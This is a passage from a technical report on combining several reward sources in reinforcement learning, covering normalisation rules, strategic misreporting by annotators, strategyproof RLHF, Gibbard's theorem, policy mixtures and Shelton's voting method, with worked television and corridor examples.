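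Statisticians can multiply the gap r(x) − r(y) by a factor β for each annotator. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a larger β means the annotator's choices follow the underlying reward more closely. But only the product of β and the gap affects the probabilities, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves them unchanged.

If all annotators share one reward, their answers can still show which annotators are more consistent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with a consistency factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* fixes the remaining scale by setting a maximum for trust in an expert. These methods suit rewards that are evidence about one truth, because two people with different rewards have no shared quantity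 to compare their consistency against.

### One judge with two objectives

Comparisons can provide somewhat more information when one person judges several objectives together. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), an expert who compares two runs can give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. In their model, clear preferences depend on the sum of the differences across objectives. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences spread apart, at a rate set by the expert's sensitivity to conflict.

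An expert who sees large conflicts but has low sensitivity gives the same answers as one who sees small conflicts and has high sensitivity. Drago and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the expert's answer probabilities therefore fixes only the equal-weight sum. It leaves each objective's deviation from the average known only up to an unknown factor s. (The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the comparisons are varied enough.)

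Suppose s is ½ in the television example. Plan A's returns of (10, 0) average 5, and halving their deviations from that average gives learned returns of (7.5, 2.5). Plan B's learned returns are (2.5, 7.5), and plan C's are still (8, 8). A designer who sets weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should get plan A, but on the learned returns A scores 7 and C scores 8, so the agent chooses C. A chosen weight w acts as a true weight of ½ + s(w − ½), which turns 0.9 into 0.7. Every weight from 0 to 1 becomes a true weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and no setting leads to plan A or plan B.

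With two objectives and s below 1, every policy found this way is still Pareto-optimal, and equal weights give the right policy for any s. The designer can keep s from exceeding 1 by assuming a high enough sensitivity, but the extreme trade-offs are then missing. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of individual rewards fit the same answers, and for three objectives the guarantee at extreme weights is only approximate.

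One person's trade-offs between the two objectives put them on a common scale if that person's clear preferences follow the unweighted sum. Comparisons from two residents who each judge films only by their own taste don't provide that scale.

### Imposing a unit

A designer who can't find a common unit can impose one through normalisation, which divides each source's reward by some measure of the spread of that source's returns. Multiplying a reward by five also multiplies the spread by five, so the normalised reward stays the same.

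Min-max normalisation divides by the gap between the source's best and worst returns. Mean-max divides by the gap between its best and average returns. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so that every source has a variance of 1. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has also proposed dividing by the gap between the source's return from its own best policy and its return from the mixture, also called a random dictator.

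*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these rules as measuring how much a source would pay to take control of the agent. Under min-max, the source takes control from a nemesis who would minimise its reward. Under mean-max, the source takes control from someone who picks at random. The variance rule can't be interpreted this way because it depends on squared differences.

In the television example, all four rules give the two residents equal weight because their returns are symmetric. The rules differ if we add a plan D worth 0 to resident 1 and −90 to resident 2. In the table, pⱼ is the probability that the mixture draws source j's optimum πⱼ, which is ½ for each source here, and averages count every plan equally.

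| Rule | Divisor for source i | Divisors for plans A to C | Divisors with plan D | Choice with plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | max Rᵢ − min Rᵢ | 10 and 10 | 10 and 100 | A |
| Mean-max | max Rᵢ − mean Rᵢ | 4 and 4 | 5.5 and 28 | A |
| Variance | √(mean of (Rᵢ − mean Rᵢ)²) | 4.3 and 4.3 | 4.6 and 41.7 | A |
| Armstrong's | max Rᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼRᵢ(πⱼ) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | C |

Under min-max scaling, plan A originally scored 1 and plan C scored 1.6. Adding plan D shrinks resident 2's scaled returns to a tenth of their former size, so A still scores 1 but C now scores 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88. Although nobody would ever choose D, adding it makes the agent switch from C to A, and resident 2 loses the whole return of 8. The worse resident 2's worst possible outcome is, the less weight the agent gives to resident 2's preferences among the other plans.

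Cotton-Barratt et al. give a more vivid example against min-max. Sophie is unsure which moral theory is right, so she weights each theory by its probability. This is the same weighted sum, with theories as the reward sources. She gives 99 per cent to a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly all other distinctions are trivial. Min-max makes a lie as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Under min-max, Sophie must therefore not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the absolute view is only 0.000001 per cent.

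### Replies for min-max and for variance

Mean-max and variance also fail the test with plan D, but a designer can fix this by weighting each plan in their averages by how likely it is to be an option at all. If D gets a probability of 1 per cent and the other plans get 33 per cent each, the two standard deviations are about 4.3 and 10.5, and the agent goes back to C. This doesn't help min-max, because even a very unlikely plan can set the minimum.

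One advantage of min-max is that duplicate plans don't affect it. Suppose the menu lists plan A five times, in versions that differ only in screen brightness. If every entry counts equally, the mean-max divisors become about 1.7 for resident 1 and 7.4 for resident 2, and the agent switches from C to A. The min-max divisors both stay at 10. Duplicates are hard to avoid in reinforcement learning because many policies differ only in situations that rarely arise.

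Variance normalisation is also sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose resident 1 cares only about weekday evenings and resident 2 only about weekend evenings. The designer now lets the policy depend on the weekend weather, which affects neither resident's reward. A random policy then makes two independent weekend choices instead of one, and averaging them lowers resident 2's standard deviation by a factor of √2, so resident 2's weight rises by 41 per cent. Min-max and mean-max normalisation leave the weights unchanged.

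The positive argument for variance assumes that every source should have equal influence. A source that assigns the same return to all plans has no influence on the choice, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors measure a source's influence by the distance from its returns to the nearest constant list. For returns of 10, 0 and 8, that list repeats the average, 6, and the straight-line distance is √(16 + 36 + 4), or about 7.5. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so sources with equal influence must have equal variance.

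The result depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest single deviation, the same argument leads to min-max. If it is the sum of the deviations, the argument leads to a rule based on average distance from the median. A further argument, borrowed from the theory of voting power, requires that a tiny increase in a source's weight raise that source's expected return, in normalised units, by the same amount for every source. Under strong assumptions of ignorance about the other sources, only variance normalisation meets this condition. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision and ignores how much the change is worth, the argument instead leads to equalising the average difference between two plans. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively favour variance, and these arguments seem to support no stronger conclusion.

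If resident 2 really does care ten times as much as resident 1, all of these normalisation rules remove that difference along with the arbitrary units. Some people welcome this because it stops a person with extreme preferences from deciding everything. A designer with independent evidence of how much each person has at stake may prefer to use it. One option is to treat some common resource, such as an extra hour of television, as worth the same to everybody, but then someone who hardly values the resource gets an enormous weight.

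### One decision at a time, or all together

A designer also has to choose which set of plans to measure the spread over. A narrow normalisation starts afresh in each decision. A broad one sets a single scale for all the decisions that the agent might face. (Training on several rewards raises a similar choice, between scaling within each prompt and across many.)

Narrow rules can lead the agent in circles. Suppose three sources with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 value three films as follows:

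| Film | Source with weight 0.4 | Source with weight 0.3 | Source with weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two films are available, a narrow rule gives every source the same gap between them, so the film preferred by sources with more total weight wins. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. A fixed scale can't produce this cycle, because each film has the same total score in every comparison.

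A broad scale also lets a source count for more on occasions when it has more at stake. Suppose the usual three plans are available every evening, but on half of the evenings the outcome matters ten times as much to resident 2. Resident 2's range is 10 on ordinary evenings and 100 on special ones, an average of 55, while resident 1's is always 10. Broad min-max chooses A on ordinary evenings, where A scores 1 and C scores 0.95, and C on special evenings. Narrow min-max chooses C every evening.

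Broad rules are much harder to apply because the designer has to know where each plan stands among all the plans that might ever come up. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept this because they want a standard for the right choice, not a practical procedure. Also, if the scale is fixed in advance and the stakes for one source turn out far higher than the designer expected, that source gets more influence than intended.

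### Scaling by the mixture

Armstrong's rule passes the test with plan D because the mixture only follows policies that are optimal for one of the sources. Duplicates don't affect it either. It is weak when the sources have unequal weights.

Suppose the designer gives probability 0.7 to reward 1 being correct and 0.3 to reward 2. With these probabilities as weights, a ratio of about 2.3, plan C scores 8 and plan A scores 7, so the agent chooses C. Under Armstrong's rule, the mixture follows A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so it scores 7 on reward 1 and 3 on reward 2. These scores are 3 and 7 points below the maximum of 10. Dividing each probability by its gap gives weights of 0.7/3 and 0.3/7, a ratio of about 5.4, which is the square of the original ratio. Plan A now scores 2.33 and plan C scores 2.21, so the agent switches to A.

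A likely reward is counted twice because it has a larger weight in the sum and also does better in the mixture, which shrinks its gap and increases its weight again. Groups of similar rewards have the same advantage. If nine out of ten equally likely rewards favour plan A and one favours plan B, the nine together should have 9 times the weight of the one, but under this rule they have 81 times its weight.

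One repair is to replace each probability with its square root and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example this restores the ratio of 2.3 exactly. But the weights then change abruptly when two increasingly similar rewards become identical and are merged into one, because two sources with probability 0.35 each have square roots that add up to 1.18, while a single source with 0.7 has a square root of 0.84. Another repair is to draw every source with equal chance in the mixture and use the probabilities only in the sum. This brings back C in the example with 0.7 and 0.3, but does nothing about the nine similar rewards.

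The rule also divides by zero if the mixture is already optimal for some source. This can happen only if every other source's optimal policy is also optimal for that one, so the agent can maximise that source's reward and use the other rewards to choose among the policies that do so.

### Exaggerating on purpose

So far the multiplier has been an accident of measurement, but someone who supplies a reward and knows how the agent decides can also choose the multiplier deliberately. If resident 2 reports five times the true reward under equal weights, the agent switches from C to B, and resident 2's return rises from 8 to 10.

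Since more weight never lowers a source's return, exaggeration is safe as long as the other reports stay the same. But resident 1 can also multiply by five, which brings back plan C, and resident 2 can then multiply by 25. A limit on the numbers stops the escalation, but by then both reports are at the limit and contain no information about how much either resident cares.

Normalisation makes this lie ineffective because the factor of five cancels, but a source can still gain by misreporting how its plans compare. Suppose the list also includes plan E, worth (6, 9.5), alongside A, B and C. Under min-max normalisation with honest reports, C scores 1.6 and E scores 1.55, so the agent chooses C. If resident 2 claims that C is worth only 7, C's score falls to 1.5, the agent chooses E, and resident 2 gets 9.5 instead of 8. If D replaces E on the list, resident 2 gains by hiding their fear of D.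 Claiming that D is worth 0 restores equal weights and raises resident 2's return from 0 to 8.

Sources can sabotage each other under Armstrong's rule if they can name their own favourite policies. Resident 1 could name a policy worth (9.9, −90). Resident 1 would lose almost nothing, but the mixture would become terrible for resident 2, whose gap would grow from 5 to 50. The agent would then choose plan A. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* acknowledges that its method gives sources a reason to lie and calls this unavoidable in bargaining.

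### When annotators have a stake

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem when people's comparisons train the agent. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. They prove that two published methods are not strategyproof, one that maximises the sum of the annotators' estimated rewards and one that maximises the smallest of those rewards.

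Their example for the sum has two annotators and two features. Annotator 1 values only the first feature, and annotator 2 only the second. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, answer a has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for answer a drops to 0.5, while answer b stays at 0.75. The agent then chooses answer b, and annotator 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

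One annotator's false report can destroy nearly all of the true total value. In one instance of the construction, ten annotators each value answer a at about 1, and an eleventh values it at 0 and answer b at 0.01. Answer b also has a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh annotator claims to value this feature at 10, which is just enough for b to win. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.01, and the eleventh annotator gains 0.01. A limit on the size of a reported reward doesn't prevent this, because the ten honest annotators' reports are far below it.

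Removing the incentive to lie can also lower the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. They start from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. When three or more outcomes can win, a deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying must always follow one fixed voter. A randomized rule can also draw the voter at random, or choose between two outcomes fixed in advance. Now suppose each annotator has a favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and a compromise is worth almost 1 to everybody. Following any one annotator gives a total of about 1, while the compromise gives about k. In the television example, where C is the compromise, the loss is smaller, with a total of 10 instead of 16.

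Extra assumptions allow a better method, which estimates each annotator's reward, takes the median of the estimates for each feature separately, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the remaining uncertainty allows. An annotator who already wants more of a feature than the median can't move the median by exaggerating. Any gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator provides. This result assumes that the agent can adjust each feature independently, which it can't do when more of one feature means less of another.

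Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that their policy approaches the best total as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many annotators, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle. But if 51 per cent of people mildly want a feature and 49 per cent strongly object to it, the median opinion is mildly in favour, however many people answer.

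Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave out the estimation problem and ask which ways of combining known preferences are strategyproof. One answer is to discard the strength of preferences altogether. For each pair of answers, the system records only which one each person prefers, and an extra vote for an answer can never make that answer less likely. Exaggeration then has no effect, and voting for the answer one likes less can only backfire. (A random dictatorship belongs to the same family; the next section explains why lying to it is pointless.)

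Under these rules, a minority's strong preferences can lose to a majority's weak ones. If ten people prefer one answer by 1 point each and an eleventh prefers the other by 1,000, a majority vote goes against the eleventh. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's share of the best total can be arbitrarily small for this reason. In their tests on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the total because this pattern did not arise.

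They also show that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons is strategyproof in a special case. The annotators must be perfectly consistent, the pairs in training must match those in use, and the model must choose randomly within each pair, in proportion to the votes. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that pooling comparisons works like a Borda count, an election in which each option scores points for the options it beats, and that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. The two results concern different uses of the reward. When the model picks the single answer with the highest pooled score, an annotator can help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison. This tactic doesn't work when the model answers each pair in proportion to the votes, because there is no single winner to manipulate.

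Another approach is to give workers an incentive to answer honestly over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback in rounds and adjusts each worker's weight after every round. The aim is for honest workers to end up with more influence or pay than those who misreport. This makes most sense when the rewards are evidence, because the platform can then raise the weights of workers whose answers prove accurate. If the rewards are claims, there is no right answer to check them against.

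## Mixing separately optimal policies

A designer who can't find a common unit for the rewards can optimize a separate policy for each source and mix the policies, instead of adding the rewards. There are several ways to mix two policies, and they can earn very different returns.

### One coin toss or many

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, three steps from either end, and can take three steps. Source 1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the left end, and source 2 gives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right end. The optimal policy for source 1 always steps left, and the optimal policy for source 2 always steps right.

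If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each run and follows the chosen policy throughout, it reaches each end in half of its runs, so each source's return is 1/2. This is the mixture defined earlier. In any environment, its return vector is the weighted average of its policies' return vectors. With probabilities p₁ and p₂, source i's return is p₁ × Rᵢ(π₁) + p₂ × Rᵢ(π₂).

State-by-state mixing averages the two policies' action probabilities in every position, so the agent tosses a new coin before each step. It reaches an end only if all three tosses agree, which has probability 1/8 for each end. In the other three quarters of runs, it earns no reward from either source. If the ends were ten steps away and the agent had ten steps, it would reach each end with probability 1/1024 under state-by-state mixing, but still 1/2 under the mixture.

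The agent can also alternate between the policies. Roijers and colleagues describe a problem with one situation and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. With γ = 0.9, a coin toss between always taking the first action and always taking the second has an expected return of (15, 15). Alternating between them returns about (15.8, 14.2), and always taking the third action returns only (10, 10). Alternation needs no randomness, and every run earns reward from both sources. However, the agent has to remember which policy is next, and the return is higher for the source whose policy goes first. In the corridor, the agent would have to follow one policy for a whole run before switching, because it makes no progress if it alternates at every step.

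### One policy with the mixture's returns

A single policy that looks only at the current situation can earn exactly the same returns as a mixture. Returns depend only on the occupancy measure, so the policy just has to match the mixture's average visits. Write dⱼ(s, a) for the visits of policy j to situation s in which it takes action a, and dⱼ(s) for all its visits to s. The matching policy is

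π(a | s) = Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ(s, a) / Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ(s).

In the corridor, with positions numbered from the middle and no discounting, this gives:

| Position | Visits by source 1's optimum | Visits by source 2's optimum | Average visits, then left | Average visits, then right | Probability of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
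| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The agent tosses a coin in the middle and then keeps going the same way, so each source gets 1/2.

The formula is a weighted average of the policies' action probabilities. In situation s, the weight of policy j is its share of the visits to s, pⱼdⱼ(s) / Σₖ pₖdₖ(s). State-by-state mixing uses the fixed weight pⱼ instead, so at position −1 it gives half the weight to a policy that never reaches it.

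*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that discounting guarantees the construction works for any policy within a run, including one with memory. Without discounting, an agent may visit some situations infinitely often, and then there may be no matching policy.

The matching policy has the same average visits, but its individual runs can differ. In a simple example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats the action three times, the matching policy without discounting continues with probability 3/4 at every step. Both policies have runs of four steps on average, but the matching policy's runs vary in length. This is why *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) warns that a policy based on the current situation may be unable to represent a mixture.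 The first coin toss affects all the later actions, and the current situation may not reveal its result.

The difference matters to anyone who cares about single runs. On the television that returns to a menu after every film, a mixture shows one resident's films for the whole run. The matching policy chooses randomly between the residents at every menu, so most long runs contain films for both, although the returns are the same. For a language model, however, the situation includes all the text so far, so the matching policy produces each answer with the same probability as the mixture.

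Every randomised policy can also be turned into a mixture of deterministic ones. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves this for runs of fixed length. Before the run starts, the agent draws an action for every situation and time step, and the resulting list is a deterministic policy. State-by-state mixing in the corridor is therefore also a mixture of deterministic policies, but most of them turn back at some point.

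### Situations that only the other policy reaches

State-by-state mixing does worse in the corridor because of how each source's optimal policy acts on the other source's side. At position 1 with two steps remaining, the agent can no longer reach the left end, so source 1 gains nothing from stepping left. If source 1's optimal policy stepped right there, and source 2's stepped left in the corresponding state on the other side, state-by-state mixing would give each source 1/2.

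State-by-state mixing can even beat the mixture for both sources. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In the left room it can take (10, 0) or (8, 8), and in the right room (0, 10) or (8, 8). Source 1's optimum goes left and takes (10, 0), but would take (8, 8) in the right room. Source 2's optimum goes right and takes (0, 10), but would take (8, 8) in the left room. An equal mixture of the two is worth (5, 5). With equal state-by-state mixing, the four outcomes are equally likely, so each source gets (10 + 8 + 8 + 0)/4 = 6.5 on average.

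The two procedures earn the same returns when the policies visit every situation equally often, as they do with the television menu. State-by-state mixing also produces an optimal policy if all the policies are optimal for the same reward. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves this for long-run average reward in problems where, roughly, the agent can't get stuck in one part of the environment.

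*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows another case where mixing is safe. Two deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the Pareto-optimal boundary almost always differ in only one situation. Randomising between their actions in that situation moves the return vector along the edge between the two corners, so the mixed policy is still Pareto-optimal. However, separately optimal policies are often not neighbours. In the television example, plan C lies between A and B on the boundary. Roijers and colleagues advise against mixing non-adjacent policies because the results fall below the boundary.

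### What a mixture guarantees

From here on, mixing means drawing one source's optimal policy at random for each run. A designer needs each source's best policy and a probability for each source, but doesn't have to compare one source's rewards with another's. If resident 2's rewards were multiplied by a thousand, B would still be resident 2's favourite, and the designer would still choose the policy by flipping a fair coin. The same holds for any other change to resident 2's rewards that keeps B as the favourite.

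Mixing also guarantees each source a minimum expected return. If source i has probability pᵢ, its expected return is at least pᵢ × (its best) + (1 − pᵢ) × (its worst). A source with probability ½ therefore gets at least halfway from its worst return to its best, in its own units. This guarantee may be weak if the worst return is very low. If resident 1's favourite plan were worth −90 to resident 2, and resident 2's own favourite were worth 10, a fair coin would give resident 2 an expected return of −40.

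A resident gains nothing by lying about their favourite plan. Resident 2's report can't change the probabilities of the draw, and it matters only if the agent draws resident 2. The agent then follows the plan that resident 2 named, so resident 2 does best by naming their true favourite. This guarantee assumes a fixed list of sources. If two residents have equal chances and one registers under a second name, that resident's chance of being drawn rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

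Ties complicate this. Suppose resident 1 has two favourite plans, worth (10, 0) and (10, 3) to residents 1 and 2. If the agent always follows the first plan, resident 2 loses 3 and nobody gains. One remedy is to put the sources in a random order and let each choose among the plans that the earlier sources like equally well. No source can then gain by misreporting its preferences, and no other plan is better for some sources and worse for none than the one chosen. But another lottery over plans may still be better for some sources and worse for none. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties preserves both honesty and efficiency in this stricter sense. Ties are common in reinforcement learning because policies often differ only in situations that don't affect a source's reward.

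### Gibbard's theorem

Economists call this kind of draw a random dictatorship. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked what other combinations of voting and chance give no voter a reason to lie. Each voter ranks a finite list of alternatives without ties, and a scheme turns the rankings into a probability for each alternative. The scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

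Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes of two kinds. Either a single voter's ballot decides the outcome, or only two alternatives, fixed in advance, can win. One such lottery is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them.

An early step in the proof shows how tightly the requirement of honest voting restricts the rule. If a voter reorders only their top three alternatives, the total probability of those three must not change. Otherwise, a voter who valued all three at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0 would submit whichever order gave the three the higher total, even if it wasn't their true order. The same holds for any number of top alternatives, so swapping two neighbours on a ballot can only shift probability between those two.

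Some of the remaining schemes, such as a majority vote between two randomly chosen alternatives, can still adopt an alternative that everybody likes less than another. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with the corollary that if there are at least three alternatives, any remaining scheme that never does this must be a random dictatorship with fixed probabilities.

Giving up that last condition can help everyone. Gibbard mentions a scheme of Richard Zeckhauser's in which each voter puts several ballots in the hat, with more for the choices they rank higher. With two ballots for the first choice, one for the second and none for the third, plans A, B and C each have probability 1/3, so each resident expects (10 + 0 + 8)/3 = 6 instead of 5. The scheme is still strategyproof. But if both residents preferred A to B and B to C, it would still choose B a third of the time.

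Another corollary is that a strategyproof scheme must follow one fixed voter if it is never to produce a lottery when everyone would prefer another. The proof uses a compromise like plan C. Suppose resident 1's ballot is drawn with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. Both residents might prefer some compromise to the draw, with resident 1 valuing it above 10p and resident 2 valuing it above 10(1 − p). The random dictatorship still gives the compromise no chance, because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard concluded that strategyproof schemes are grossly defective as ways of making community decisions.

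Gibbard's schemes use only rankings. An agent with several reward sources usually has numbers, but these turn out not to help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof of a theorem by Aanund Hylland. Voters report a utility for every alternative, scaled so that their single favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. With at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof schemes that always adopt everybody's favourite when there is one. In the paper's example, a thousand voters have a thousand different favourites but share the same second choice, and a random dictatorship never picks it.

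Hylland's theorem requires that voters can express arbitrarily small differences in utility. Dutta and colleagues construct a strategyproof scheme for two voters and three alternatives that gives a compromise some probability if utilities come only in steps of a fixed size. With steps of one quarter, that probability can reach 0.2. Each resident's expected return would then rise from 5 to 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 5.5 if plan C were worth 7.5 to both. As the steps get smaller, the probability of a compromise falls to zero.

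Both theorems also assume that voters could have any preferences. In an environment with many steps, rewards attached to situations and actions can't produce every possible ranking of the policies, so other strategyproof methods may exist there. The theorems are less relevant when the sources are fixed graders, because these don't misreport their scores to influence the outcome.

### Shelton's votes

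The example of a television that picks programmes, from the start of this report, comes from a paper in which Shelton developed another way to avoid comparing rewards. His agent gives every source equal influence over the policy and applies each source's influence where it matters most.

Each source s has one unit of effort to divide among the agent's observations. Write αₛ(x) for the effort it spends on observation x, and vₛ(x, a) for its vote for action a there, where the votes for each observation add up to 1. The policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

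π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x).

The algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no source can raise its own return by changing its votes while the others keep theirs. Each source's votes therefore depend on the others', so the result can differ from an average of the individual optima. Suppose the best policy for source 1 is always action 1, and the best for source 2 is an equal mix of actions 1 and 2. Source 1 votes entirely for action 1 and source 2 entirely for action 2, which produces the equal mix. If source 1 leaves, source 2's votes produce action 2 every time. Shelton therefore stores each source's preferences and recalculates the votes whenever a source arrives or leaves.

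He estimates the preferences by trying out policies, recording the average reward from each source, and fitting

Rₛ ≈ bₛ − kₛ Σₓ βₛ(x) Σₐ pₛ(x, a) log(pₛ(x, a) / π(x, a)).

Here pₛ is the source's ideal policy and βₛ(x) is the importance of observation x to the source. The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy is from the ideal and equals zero when they match. Multiplying a source's reward by five changes only kₛ and bₛ, and neither affects which votes are best for the source. Shelton also wanted the method to ignore other order-preserving changes to the returns, such as squaring them when they are positive, but these changes can alter the fitted ideal and importance.

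Voting works well when the sources' rewards depend on different situations. Suppose resident 1 cares only about weekday evenings and resident 2 only about weekends. Each can put all their voting effort into the times they care about, and both get everything they want, whereas a mixture guarantees each only half.

Shelton's method works badly when there is a good compromise. If plans A, B and C are three actions in a single situation and the estimates are exact, the method is a random dictatorship. Resident 1 does best by voting for A and resident 2 by voting for B, whatever the other does. The equilibrium is the coin toss between A and B, which gives each resident 5 on average, although both would get 8 if they both voted for C.

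### Three delivery points

In Shelton's first experiment, an agent carries cargo. From a central junction it can go to a loading place or to one of three delivery points, each with its own source that gives a reward of 1 for a delivery. The agent can't see whether it is carrying anything and has no memory, so its best policy has to be random. For a single source, the algorithm found that the best policy chooses the loading place and that source's delivery point equally often. With all three sources, it consistently settled on choosing each of the four destinations about equally often. When Shelton removed one source, the policy adapted without further learning.

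The uniform policy isn't very good for any source. The agent carries cargo only if its previous trip was to the loading place, so a source's return per trip is the probability of loading times the probability of visiting that source's delivery point.

| Method | Probability of loading | Return per trip to each source |
|---|---|---|
| Shelton's equilibrium | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| State-by-state mixing of the individual optima | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 |
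| Mixture | 1/2 | 1/3 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/12 |

Every source would get a third more from either kind of mixing than at equilibrium. A policy that loads half the time and visits the delivery points equally often also maximises the equal-weight sum. Rewards are lower at equilibrium because all three sources benefit from loading, but each does better when the others' votes go to it. At equilibrium, each source gives a quarter of its vote to loading and the rest to its own delivery point. If they all gave half to loading, each would gain by moving some of its vote back to its own delivery point.

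Shelton writes that setting the votes this way ensures that no source could do better by "lying" about its true reward, but this holds only if the other sources' votes stay the same. If one source falsely reports a reward for every visit to its delivery point, with or without cargo, the algorithm puts that source's whole vote on its delivery point. It also increases each other source's vote for loading from a quarter to a third. The agent then loads with probability 2/9 and visits the lying source's delivery point with probability 1/3, so that source's true return is 2/27, or about 0.074, compared with 0.0625 for honesty. Each honest source's return drops to 4/81, or about 0.049.

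This calculation uses the exact returns, while Shelton's algorithm relies on fitted estimates. The form of these estimates suits problems with a single best solution, and Shelton expected the biggest improvement to come from changing it. For example, an agent with one bit of memory could use either value of the bit to mean "loaded". That would create two very different ideal policies, and a formula with one ideal can't describe both. In his doctoral thesis, *Importance sampling for reinforcement learning with multiple objectives* (2001), Shelton developed an estimator that reweights past runs to predict the return of untried policies. He used these predictions to balance several objectives as conditions change, and applied the method to an automated market-maker, a program that offers to buy and sell in an electronic market.

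### Two one-way doors

Shelton's second experiment supports his case against summing and mixing. The agent starts at a junction, state 5, in a row of states. Each end of the row has a one-way door, four steps from the junction. Source 1 rewards the agent for passing through the left door, and source 2 for passing through the right door. Beyond each door, a path leads back to the junction. One action in ten moves the agent the wrong way.

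The two separately optimal policies go in different directions in the row, but both return the agent to the junction once it is through a door. Both concentrate most of their effort at the junction. The mixed policy picks a direction at random there and then follows the corresponding loop.

Shelton argues that mixing the two estimated optimal policies would be far worse, because the agent would choose left or right at random throughout the row and spend most of its time near the junction. He is describing a mixture applied state by state. An agent that wanders at random needs 16 steps on average to reach a door, whereas Shelton's policy needs fewer than five. But if the agent draws one of the two policies and follows it for the whole run, it goes straight to that source's door every time. Each source then does only slightly worse than under Shelton's policy. The difference comes from slips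 at the junction, where the policy that is optimal for one source turns back and Shelton's agent continues round the other loop.

Shelton objects that an agent given the summed reward will find it optimal to circle one loop and have no incentive to visit the other. If the loops are equally long, as they appear to be, the agent has no incentive to avoid the other loop either. Shelton's own policy then earns the highest possible sum, as do policies that always go left or always go right at the junction. A designer could therefore get the same behaviour by summing the rewards and telling the agent to break ties at random. Even without that instruction, an agent that always tries to go left would slip and go round the right-hand loop about one time in ten.

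But the tie would break if source 2's reward were slightly larger or its loop slightly shorter. The summed reward would then always favour going right at the junction, and source 1 would get only the runs that start with a slip. Rescaling a reward doesn't affect Shelton's votes or the mixture. When a source leaves, the designer can immediately recompute the votes or remove that source's policy from the draw, while an agent trained only on the sum would have to learn a new policy.

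## When one policy beats the mixture for every source

A mixture needs no common unit for the rewards, but in the television example it returns (5, 5), while plan C returns (8, 8). In other problems, no policy improves on the coin toss. A designer who doesn't want to choose the policy with a weighted sum can still use weighted sums to tell the two cases apart.

### A test with weights

Suppose a mixture draws πⱼ, the individual optimum of source j, with probability pⱼ, and every pⱼ is above zero. For any weights, the weighted sum of the mixture's returns is

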